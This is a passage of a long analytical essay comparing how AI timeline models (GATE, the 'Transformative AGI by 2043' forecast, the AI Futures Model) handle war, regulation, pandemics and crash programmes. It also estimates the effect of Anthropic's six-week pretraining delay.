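Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why real companies invest so much less. AI firms may capture only a small part of the benefits. Investors may doubt that AI can automate everything, and may also expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits heavily. If they do expect this, the possibility of regulation is already delaying AI, and a model whose planner expects no regulation will overstate investment even if governments never regulate AI.

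The high starting point makes GATE particularly unsuitable for studying a crash programme. A government that spent 1 percent of its country's output on AI would be making an extraordinary effort, but in the default run this would be a severe cut. The model's planner also avoids duplicated work, while real companies in a race often train similar models separately. Benzell suggested dividing the model's training compute among five leading labs, though he thought this might slow progress by only about a year. A state project that merged those labs would reduce duplication, but GATE would show no gain because it already assumes there is none.

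Benzell and Fradkin also noted that a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would imply a different rate of saving and investment, set by politics. Benzell wanted users to be able to choose that rate, and had told Besiroglu so about a year before their discussion. He also wanted a setting for how much governments speed up or slow down AI, for example through licensing rules or safety checks.

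Letting users choose the investment rate would allow them to model unexpected shocks as well as a crash programme. With fixed rules for dividing output and compute, a program could calculate each year from the one before, and nobody in the model would need to know the future. A user could then halve the stock of chips in 2035 without anyone in the model anticipating it in 2025. GATE would no longer explain why people invest in AI, but its current explanation produces an investment figure 125 times the roughly $200 billion that major AI firms spent in 2024.

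## A forecast with explicit probabilities for war, pandemic and regulation

Unlike GATE and the three models before it, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes a probability of war. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote it for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer was a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had earlier advised semiconductor companies.

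Their forecast is about "transformative AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical jobs, at or below the cost of human labor. They set that cost at $25 an hour, so a system that reasoned better than every scientist but cost far more than that to run would not count. They considered ordinary AGI by 2043 much more likely.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten conditions that must all be met by 2043, estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are met, and multiplies the probabilities.

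| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.06% |
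| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.06 percent and the five derailment terms to 37.7 percent. The technical steps reduce the forecast by a factor of 94, and the derailment terms reduce it by a further factor of 2.7. On a log scale, the derailment terms account for about 18 percent of the total reduction. Someone who dismissed all five would still get 1.06 percent, slightly above the 1 percent threshold in the paper's title.

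The cost of running AGI lowers the forecast more than all the shocks combined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only a 16 percent chance that AGI will be cheap enough to run, largely because they estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure.

### Where the derailment probabilities come from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40 percent chance that a severe war breaks out by 2042 in a world on course for transformative AGI, and a 75 percent chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2043. Multiplying the two gives a 30 percent chance that war derails AGI. They support the estimate with tables of forecasts about Taiwan and assume that a world approaching transformative AGI has a higher risk of war.

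Their 40 percent was not alarmist for 2023. The Metaculus forecast that Davidson's reviewer used gave the same probability for an invasion of Taiwan alone, and by the earlier date of 2035. Their figure works out at about 2.5 percent a year, so a forecast covering fewer years would include less of this risk.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect an invasion to cut the supply of AI chips from TSMC drastically for many years. Readers challenged this when they posted a version of the paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. One pointed out that Samsung was perhaps only a generation behind TSMC and had recently made Nvidia's best chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that the switch would still take a handful of years. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity while Samsung worked out which existing contracts it could escape. Engineers would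 have to adapt the chip designs to Samsung's factories and fix the early manufacturing problems. TSMC's other customers would want the same capacity, so somebody would have to build new factories, and investors might hesitate while the war could still spread.

This account avoids the main weakness of the 20-month estimate by Davidson's reviewer, but it fits poorly with the 75 percent. According to the same reply, a delay of a few years might have a 50/50 chance of pushing transformative AGI past 2043. If that applied to every severe war, the chance of derailment would be 20 percent instead of 30. A wider war could do more damage than the loss of TSMC, which may explain the 75 percent. Using 20 percent would raise the forecast only from 0.40 to 0.46 percent.

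A reader also argued that Taiwan would matter much less if chip production had expanded massively, as the war term assumes. The authors called this a great criticism and said they might have anchored too much on where factories were in 2023. So far the criticism has not held up, because AI still depends on the same foundry even though chip sales have grown enormously since then.

The other four terms rest on thinner evidence.

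| Derailment | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 30% | A judgement that the risk rises as transformative AGI gets closer |
| AI-caused delay | 10% | A superintelligent but expensive AGI might warn people to slow down |
| Pandemic | 10% | Natural pandemics become less likely and engineered ones more likely |
| Severe depression | 5% | About 0.5% a year, or 10% over 20 years, with half of depressions causing derailment |

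The pandemic term must refer to something much worse than COVID-19, since AI compute kept growing through 2020. One reader objected to the depression term after finding no slowdown in patents, published papers or the size of AI models following financial crises, and guessed that one crisis in ten would derail transformative AGI, not one in two. The reader also thought severe depressions should be rarer than in the past if AI is about to automate most work. Both points are reasonable, though accepting the one-in-ten guess would raise the final forecast only to 0.42 percent.

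AI-caused delay is an odd item on a list of shocks. As one reader noted, if people slowed down because an AI warned them to, the slowdown would presumably come through regulation, which is already on the list. AI-caused delay is also endogenous feedback, because better AI causes it.

### Delay past a deadline

Readers disagreed about what the derailment terms measured. One asked whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a war over Taiwan would make AGI impossible. Sanders replied that they did not, and that most wars, pandemics and depressions would not delay it beyond 2043. The terms give the chance that an event pushes transformative AGI past the deadline when it would otherwise have arrived in time:

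chance of derailment = chance of the event × chance that the delay exceeds the time to spare

Suppose a war delays transformative AGI by four years. The war counts as a derailment if it moves the arrival date from 2041 to 2045, because that is past the forecast's deadline. But even a delay this long has no effect on the forecast if it moves the date from 2036 to 2040.

The terms therefore lack one part of a full shock term, a separate estimate of the size and duration of the effects. A reader can change the probability of war, but the 75 percent combines its effects into a single number. That number also depends on the technical forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think success by 2043 would probably come near the end of the period, which makes derailment easy. They acknowledge that the terms should shrink if AGI arrives within five to ten years. The 70 percent therefore doesn't apply to a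 forecast with a different deadline or more optimistic technical steps.

One critic suspected that the authors had confused the order of events, because little time would remain for a later derailment if the technical steps barely finished by 2043. The authors clarified that derailments happen before transformative AGI, in worlds that were otherwise on track for it. This fixes the logic but is harder to apply consistently, because the estimator has to imagine a world with very capable AI and booming chip factories and judge how likely a war is there, rather than in the present world.

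The same difficulty affects the links between shocks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they estimated the probability of each derailment assuming that the others had not happened. If they succeeded, multiplying the probabilities is correct however closely the shocks are related. When a reader suspected double counting, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent to them. The reader countered that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War formed a connected chain, and was right at least about the link between the Depression and the Second World War.

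Still, the forecast would stay below 1 percent even if the shocks overlapped as much as possible. If war and regulation derailed the same futures, and every derailing pandemic, depression or AI-caused delay also occurred in those futures, the chance of avoiding all five would rise from 38 to 70 percent, and the forecast from 0.40 to 0.74 percent.

### No term for a race

All five terms can only lower the forecast. None represents a crash programme, an arms race or a war that makes governments spend more on AI. One reader estimated about a 20 percent chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, with a higher chance for a war that began by 2030 and a near-zero chance for one that began in 2041. The technical probabilities could in principle include such effects, but there is no sign that they do, while the harm from war has its own term.

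Another critic proposed a matching set of "rerailments", events that put a world back on course when it would otherwise have missed the deadline. The examples were an international race towards AGI, an expensive superintelligence that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. The new formula is:

P = on track × no derailment + not on track × rerailment

If each rerailment has a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is about 14 percent. That chance applies to the 99 percent of futures that are not on track, so the forecast rises from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. Even at 1 percent each, the forecast is about 3.3 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that they had not explicitly allowed for these scenarios, that including them gives much higher numbers, and that doing so is "very reasonable".

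Only the race resembles an outside event. The other two come from AI's own progress and from growth, which Davidson's model and GATE are already designed to calculate. If only the race is counted, giving it a 5 percent chance produces a forecast of 5.3 percent, and a chance of just 0.7 percent would put the forecast above the 1 percent in the paper's title.

The critic anticipated the reply that it is easier to delay AGI in a world that would barely meet the deadline than to speed it up in a world that would miss it by decades. That reply is correct, and 5 percent for a successful race is probably too high given the authors' own technical views. But their conclusion requires the chance of such a speedup to be well under 1 percent, and they offered no argument that it is. For a forecast this close to zero, leaving out accelerating events matters far more than misjudging the probability of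 war.

### Multiplying ten numbers

Several readers accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of the "multiple-stage fallacy". A forecaster can make almost any event look very unlikely, even one that goes on to happen, by breaking it into many stages, giving each a modest probability and multiplying the probabilities together. People often forget that there may be more than one way past a stage, or that success at one stage makes the next more likely.

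The post about the paper admits that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and a section of the paper addresses whether the framework is a trick. The paper argues that its steps are general enough to cover different routes to transformative AGI, and that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Without progress in AI, for example, its estimate for the expansion of chip production would have been far below 46 percent. Ten steps also don't guarantee a tiny answer, since the same framework gives 41 percent for 2100.

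A more damaging objection is that the steps can compensate for one another. The critic who raised it compared the forecast to a sum of five random quantities, each equally likely to fall above or below its average. The sum has a 50 percent chance of being above its average, but the chance that all five quantities are above theirs is only 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. In AI, very efficient algorithms reduce how many chips developers need, and very capable AI could compensate for worse robots.

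Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities. The critic answered, correctly, that this doesn't help. With five independent quantities, the conditional probabilities are still one half each and still multiply to 1 in 32. Sanders's better defence was that the paper averages over a wide range of compute requirements before settling on a single figure, which allows for some compensation between the hardware steps. But this averaging doesn't account for the shocks, which the critic thought forecasters should add up as delays. A world that was due to succeed in 2035 could go through both a two-year loss of chips and a one-year recession and still succeed well before the deadline.

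The authors asked critics to supply their own probabilities, and few did. One reader suggested combining war, recession and regulation into a single probability of serious delay. The authors replied that anyone estimating the combined figure would still look at the historical rates of wars and pandemics. Their reply was reasonable, and with separate probabilities readers can at least see which ones they disagree with.

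### What events have overtaken

The $25-an-hour step has held up worst. A top AI chip of 2023 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so matching even the low end of the brain estimate would take 100,000 of them. At $2 per chip-hour, that is nearly $5 million a day. Yet in 2023 a reader of the forum post could already point out that GPT-4 wrote text for far less than $25 an hour. AI agents now use a tiny fraction of those 100,000 chips to complete many software tasks that would take a person hours. Sanders had allowed that early AGI might need as little as 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and desk work now seems to need computing power near that end of his range.

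The 40 percent for fast learning also looks too low for such work. The authors expected learning to be slow wherever an AI has to wait for expensive feedback from the real world. Programming and mathematics largely avoid that problem because a computer can check many answers. Developers have since used this automatic feedback to improve models quickly in both fields.

Self-driving cars were Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's main example of slow learning. In 2023, Sanders doubted that Waymo's cars would generalize well to a new city and thought they handled rare situations badly. Waymo has since expanded to several more cities, and according to its published safety analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But they have also driven past stopped school buses, so less common situations still cause trouble. The lack of robots that can do most physical jobs cheaply remains an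 obstacle to transformative AGI as Sanders and Allyn-Feuer define it.

This changes how many percentage points the derailment terms take off the forecast, though not the chance that China invades Taiwan. If the technical steps now had a 60 percent chance of success, the old derailment terms would cut that to 23 percent, a loss of 37 percentage points. In 2023 they removed about two-thirds of one point.

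However, the old terms would no longer apply if transformative AGI were due in 2031. A war would then have to delay it by more than 12 years to count as a derailment, so a delay from 2031 to 2035 would not change the forecast for 2043. The war, pandemic and depression terms would therefore fall close to zero. The regulation term might not, since a ban can last indefinitely and the authors expected the risk of regulation to rise as AGI approached.

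## The AI Futures Project's models and the 2026 training delay

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. This leaves little time for a war or depression to upset the forecast, but it makes the effect of a few weeks' delay worth calculating. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put off a training run by at least six weeks, and in December 2026 the group estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

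The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Even when it was published, the scenario was faster than the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters. His median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year.

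### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

To go with the scenario, the group forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do a leading AI company's programming as well as its best engineers and much faster. One version extended the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. With its central inputs, the date was January 2027 if the trend sped up as effective compute grew, and September 2028 if the trend did not speed up. For later milestones, the group estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each one, then shortened that time to account for the help it expected from AI.

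In the model, software progress depended on labour but not on the compute that researchers need for experiments. The model also assumed that compute would stop growing once the superhuman coder arrived, so a blockade that cut off new chips after that point would not have changed the forecast.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced these forecasts in December 2025 and joined the steps in one loop. Effective compute determines how well AI can write code and how good its "research taste" is (its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). Both speed up research on algorithms, which raises effective compute again. Because this research needs chips for experiments, a chip shortage in this model would slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training runs.

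The model tracks several milestones. An Automated Coder could replace all of a company's programmers, and a Superhuman AI Researcher could replace its researchers too. The next milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is close to what most people mean by AGI.

With central inputs, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the faster version of the old model. About two years of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help before that date. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, including experiment compute added another, and new values for other inputs added the rest.

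The latest major revision came in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2× and guessed that the amount above 1× doubles every five months. He expected full automation of coding at about 20×. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. This calculation does not include compute, but in the full model, faster or slower compute growth changes the pace of the doublings.

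The revision also simulates the leading developer's training runs. Previously, a better algorithm improved the simulated AI immediately. Now the developer has to train an AI with it first, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. According to the AI Futures Project, the change also lets the model predict the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

### Compute as an outside input

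In Davidson's model and in GATE, better AI attracts money for more chips. The AI Futures Model leaves out this link and takes the growth of compute and research staff from projections the group prepared in advance, so better AI speeds up further progress only through software. A variant of the model by the forecaster ronbodkin, described in *AI Takeoff* (2026), also has compute growing at a fixed rate, about 180 percent a year, however fast AI improves. The post calls a fixed projection reasonable over about two years, "absent a market crash".

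The August version uses revenue only as another way to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, so higher revenue doesn't lead to more chip purchases in the model.

The model also leaves out AI that designs chips, runs chip factories or speeds up the wider economy. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, thinks including these would make a takeoff of five years or more quite unlikely. The omission matters less for short forecasts, because a chip factory takes years to build even if AI designs it.

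Anyone who wanted to simulate a blockade would have to lower the compute projection by hand. The December 2025 description mentions that growth could slow as developers reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, but these are the ordinary limits of a fast-growing industry rather than a sudden break in supply. The baseline may also be out of date. As of August, the AI Futures Project had not updated its projections since the previous December, although Halstead had come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure.

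### "As fast as is technically feasible"

For over a year, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for slowdowns. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters were assuming that they did not. In August the group made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, and gave government intervention as an example of what this rules out. The November 2026 forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

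Both conditions clearly exclude regulation and voluntary pauses, but it is much less clear whether they exclude war. A company that lost half its chips in a blockade could still work as fast as was technically feasible with the other half, so the forecast would fail even though the condition was met.

| Event | Does the condition exclude it? | Where a user could add it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation or a deliberate slowdown | Yes | Less compute for AI development |
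| War or blockade that cuts the chip supply | Unclear | A lower compute projection |
| Pandemic or depression | Unclear | Lower projections for compute and staff |
| State crash programme | No | A higher compute projection |

The last row is odd because *AI 2027* contains a crash programme. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes acquiring compute a high priority. When the group graded its predictions in August, it concluded that this had probably not happened. The scenario could include mobilization as a dated event, but the model uses a fixed projection that somebody would have to rewrite to account for one.

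The group considers a conditional forecast more informative than guessing how much slowdown there will be. That is sensible for people who want to bring about a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their dates indicate how soon they think the pause would have to begin. But a reader who wants to know when the AI will arrive still has to estimate how likely such a slowdown is.

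Omitting war matters less over such a short period. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast implies a 2.5 percent chance of a severe war each year, or about 3 percent before the end of 2027.

### Adjustments to the model's dates

The forecasters don't simply adopt the model's output. Each starts from a result based on his own inputs and then changes it by hand.

| Forecast | Adjustment | Main reasons |
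|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025, superhuman coder | From December 2028 to 2030 | Unknown errors in the model |
| Lifland, December 2025, Automated Coder | From late 2030 to mid-2032 | Unknown errors, shortage of training data |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Same median, more uncertainty in both directions | Intuition, caution and private information pulling different ways |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026, Automated Coder | One month earlier, slightly more confident | Agreement among methods, progress compared with *AI 2027* |
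| Halstead, August 2026, Automated Coder | From 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035 | Overconfident model, possible bottlenecks, unknown factors |

In August Lifland again moved his dates later, for the same two reasons as in December. The main reasons in the table do not include a war, a ban, a pandemic or a crash programme. The results are all-things-considered forecasts only in a limited sense, and since August they have explicitly included the condition about technical feasibility.

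Most of the adjustments to forecasts for the period after the Automated Coder make progress faster. In December 2025 Lifland raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within a further three years from 43 to 60 percent, largely because the model omits automated chip production and wider economic automation. Halstead handled the same omission by capping the length of takeoff at two, five or ten years in many of his simulations. He also gave each simulation a 25 percent chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months, in case AI research contains bottlenecks that the model omits. This minimum is the closest equivalent to a shock term in the group's forecasts because it has a probability and a size, but he meant it to represent delays within AI research.

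Lifland had moved his earlier forecast later than December 2028 to allow for unknown errors. In December 2025 he was glad he had, because 2030 then looked closer to the truth. Eleven months later, he and the rest of the group thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so if they are right, even the unadjusted date was too late, and the allowance moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

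They changed their minds mainly because of a report from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent.

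The group kept its existing model and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the 1.7× estimate. In the remaining ones, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Until then, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at 50 percent.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but thinks people are overreacting to it. One objection is that AI might automate AI research and still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields. Another is that growth in the compute available for experiments likely helped cause Anthropic's acceleration. If so, a blockade would do more damage than the filtered model implies, because some of the speed that the group credits to AI researchers would be lost when new chips stopped arriving.

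### Six weeks without pretraining

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he says that no security or safety incident prompted the decision.

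Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". A day later, Lifland (2026) reported the median effect of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and added that the model probably underestimates it slightly.

These judgements are compatible because Amodei and Lifland were considering different questions. Amodei compared six weeks with the gaps between competitors, and he noted that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, Anthropic gave up a lot. Lifland was asking when dangerous capabilities will exist.

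Lifland's estimate is for a delay in pretraining "while not stopping R&D", and it depends mostly on that condition. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing algorithms and improving existing models with the help of the AI they already have. They lose the extra help that the next model would have given them during the six weeks it is delayed.

A rough calculation shows how that loss can be so small. Suppose that existing models make research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that the next model would have made it 1.8 times as fast. For 42 days, the company works at 1.7 instead of 1.8:

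lost time = 42 × (1 − 1.7 / 1.8) = 2.3 days

The 1.8 figure is invented, but Lifland's estimate implies a similar one. Losing two to three days out of 42 means losing 5 to 7 percent of the progress the company would have made in that time.

The delayed run also starts with better algorithms and more compute, so the company recovers part of what it loses by waiting. If algorithms improve 3× a year and available compute grows by 180 percent a year, six weeks add about 13 percent to each. A run starting in January could then use roughly 28 percent more effective compute than a run of the same length starting in November.

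This assumes that the chips reserved for pretraining don't sit idle. Anthropic could use them for experiments, post-training or running AI researchers, and has strong reason to. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had perhaps just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the delay would set the company back even less than Lifland estimated. Amodei's announcement doesn't settle the question, though another reader thought it would be risky to fake such a public statement.

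Other developers also limit the effect. If a rival is three weeks behind Anthropic and keeps working at full speed, Anthropic can delay the world's first dangerous model by at most three weeks, however long it waits. This limit would matter if Anthropic stopped research altogether, but while its research continues, the delay is only a few days.

### What would turn days into weeks

Stopping research would affect the model's dates most. If every leading developer halted all AI research for six weeks, the dates would move by six weeks, or perhaps slightly less, because the compute projection follows the calendar and researchers would return to more chips than they had left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

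The effect of a delay also depends on how much the missing model would have sped up research. In the calculation above, it would have made research only 6 percent faster. If it would have doubled the speed, six weeks without it would set research back by three weeks. The same delay could therefore set research back much further later in the takeoff, when each new model may be a much better researcher than the one before.

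A short delay also adds up if developers repeat it. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how each waiting period would affect two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

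| Wait before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland's range is 60 to 90) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

A two-week wait thus has several times the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland's figures assume that the rule covers the whole takeoff, and for the longer wait he generously applied it to every incremental improvement. Researchers would always be working with somewhat outdated AI, which would delay the next improvement too, so the delay grows from one milestone to the next. Even so, Gould and Bostock find the result disappointing compared with the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. They explain that research continues with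 the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The pretraining delay has so little effect for the same reason.

Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects that include alignment. This could slow AI progress more than the late start to pretraining. In the AI Futures Model, the transfers would lower the input for research staff for as long as those employees stayed in their new jobs. Lifland's estimate of two to three days covers only the pretraining delay. The effect of the transfers depends on how much of the employees' previous work Claude can now do.

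## Whether bans and mobilization belong inside the model

A government that bans large training runs because AI has frightened its voters is responding to AI progress, as is an investor who buys more chips. Export controls and state crash programmes can also be responses to AI progress. Even a war over Taiwan's chip factories could start because one side feared losing the race to build advanced AI. Davidson's model and GATE calculate how investment responds to better AI, but not how opposition responds.

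"Exogenous", Cotra's word for the events she left out, suits an earthquake in Taiwan better than a ban caused by AI progress.

A more defensible rule would be to include only the responses that modellers can estimate. They have records of how much investors spend as revenue grows, and no comparable record of bans on AI training. But Davidson included his growth rates after wake-up even though he called them wild guesses, and a guess about how quickly opposition grows would hardly have been more speculative.

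### Barnett's objection

Cotra herself moved partway towards a model with more feedback. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the post that brought her median forward to 2040, she argued that profitable AI products would probably attract more research money than past trends implied. Matthew Barnett asked about regulation in a comment on the post.

Barnett argued that transformative AI would have to automate much of management, and so make many decisions without human approval. He doubted that politicians, voters and ethics committees would let this happen without intervening. Cars, aeroplanes and computers faced relatively few rules when they arrived, but governments regulate nuclear power and human cloning tightly, and fear of a public backlash discourages engineers from working on them.

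Barnett then based an argument for regulation on a premise of the compute-based models, that access to compute is the main constraint on AI. If so, a government that controls compute can slow AI down. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and would be hard to hide from an international task force. Barnett also pointed to 2020, when governments put more than half the world's population under stay-at-home orders. He thought a worldwide limit on making one technology had at least as much precedent as those orders had.

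Barnett wrote that if regulation delayed AI by, say, 20 years, the conditional forecasts would look bad in hindsight because they had left out one of the most decisive factors. The 20-year figure was hypothetical, but it is twice the size of the revision Cotra had just announced. Barnett accepted that a conditional forecast isn't misleading if the forecaster states the condition up front.

His point about control has held up well. AI still depends on one foundry. In their summary of a 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. But the same concentration would help a government pool chips for a crash programme. Limiting chips also wouldn't stop researchers from improving algorithms, at least for a while.

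Another reader replied that the public would react too late. The reader argued that people tend to play down an ability once AI has it, so GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 had alarmed few people, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons while very few existed. The reader also expected party politics to weaken any response, as in the pandemic, and thought governments would want AGI for themselves.

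Barnett answered that pandemic measures had faded in every country except China, so politicization probably wasn't the main reason they faded. He guessed that rules on manufacturing particular technologies had usually lasted longer. This seems right, since lockdowns disrupted almost everyone's daily life and a limit on making AI chips would not. Still, the pandemic response in 2020 is better evidence that governments can act fast than that they will keep a restriction in place for 20 years.

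The argument about race incentives is harder to dismiss. Barnett found it relatively plausible that nations would speed up as AGI approached, but he noted that people had made similar predictions about nuclear weapons. He thought the philosopher Bertrand Russell had been wrong to predict that only a world government could stop nations from building them. The comparison supports Barnett's case less than it seems to, because although most countries never built the bomb, no treaty stopped the Manhattan Project, and a timeline forecast depends on the first developer.

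### Barnett's later views and Cotra's

People have already called for AI regulation, contrary to the prediction that they would not do so until AGI arrived. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) pointed to three events within a year of ChatGPT's release: an American executive order on AI safety, a British summit and an open letter calling for a pause in scaling up models. He thought impressive language models had prompted them more than campaigning had, and he expected regulation to become stricter and broader as AI improved. He was in effect describing a feedback loop between AI progress and regulation, though without equations.

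In 2023 Barnett also gave a 10 to 50 percent chance of legal restrictions that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. A temporary pause might turn into one of these. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause could be especially hard to end, because chips and algorithms might keep improving during it. A longer pause would then lead to a larger jump in capability when it ended, which would give a nervous government more reason to extend it. A model that gives every ban a fixed duration would leave out the possibility of such extensions.

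By October 2025 Barnett was emphasizing the pressure to keep developing AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that a society can restrict a technology easily only if it has good substitutes. Countries that limited nuclear power could burn coal or gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Barnett and his co-authors conclude that banning a technology will "only delay the inevitable". The essay ends with a recruitment notice for their company, Mechanize, which has an interest in that conclusion. Even if they are right, that is no reason to leave bans out of a timeline model, because a delay changes the arrival date the model is meant to estimate.

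Cotra comments most directly on political response in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. She worries that companies will use AI almost entirely for further AI research, so people outside them will see little change until late. She thinks there is a good chance that the transition will then take only a few years, "without enough time for a robust policy response". Narayanan expects the effects to spread gradually over decades, which would give governments more time. But he also thinks governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy restrictions to prevent speculative harms. Powerful companies and academic critics had already united against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that he considered relatively weak.

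### Adding a political response

Cotra's argument implies that political feedback depends on how long takeoff lasts. An extension of Davidson's model can show how much. Suppose the chance of a ban in a given year is

h = 1% + 0.2 × a

where a is the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. Both numbers are invented. They make the chance of a ban about 2 percent a year at Davidson's wake-up threshold, 5 percent when AI can do a fifth of the tasks, and 21 percent when it can do all of them. If automation rises steadily from 20 to 100 percent, the chance of a ban at some point during takeoff is as follows.

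| Length of takeoff | Chance of a ban during it |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% |
| 3 years, Davidson's median | 34% |
| 10 years | 75% |

With the same political response, a ten-year takeoff is therefore nearly six times as likely to face a ban as a one-year takeoff. If Cotra is right that outsiders will see little of what AI can do, *a* should measure AI's visible effects rather than its capabilities, which would lower all three figures. A crash programme would need its own version of the equation.

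*Protectionism will slow the deployment of AI* describes a scenario in which AI takes over some professional work and the resulting distress leads politicians to restrict AI. Their stated reasons might have nothing to do with jobs. Such rules would mainly affect deployment, but in Davidson's model and GATE, reduced deployment would also leave less money for the next training run.

### Data centres as an early test

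American policy on data centres now provides some evidence of how governments respond. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York paused new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. New York was the first state to do this, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). At the time, large projects in the state, including data centres, were seeking grid connections totalling more than 12 gigawatts.

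The pause responds to the AI boom, but its official reasons concern electricity and the environment, not what AI can do. The amount of computing hardware can therefore trigger a political response even if the public never learns how capable the newest models are. GATE already calculates the stock of chips, so a modeller could make the chance of restrictions depend on it.

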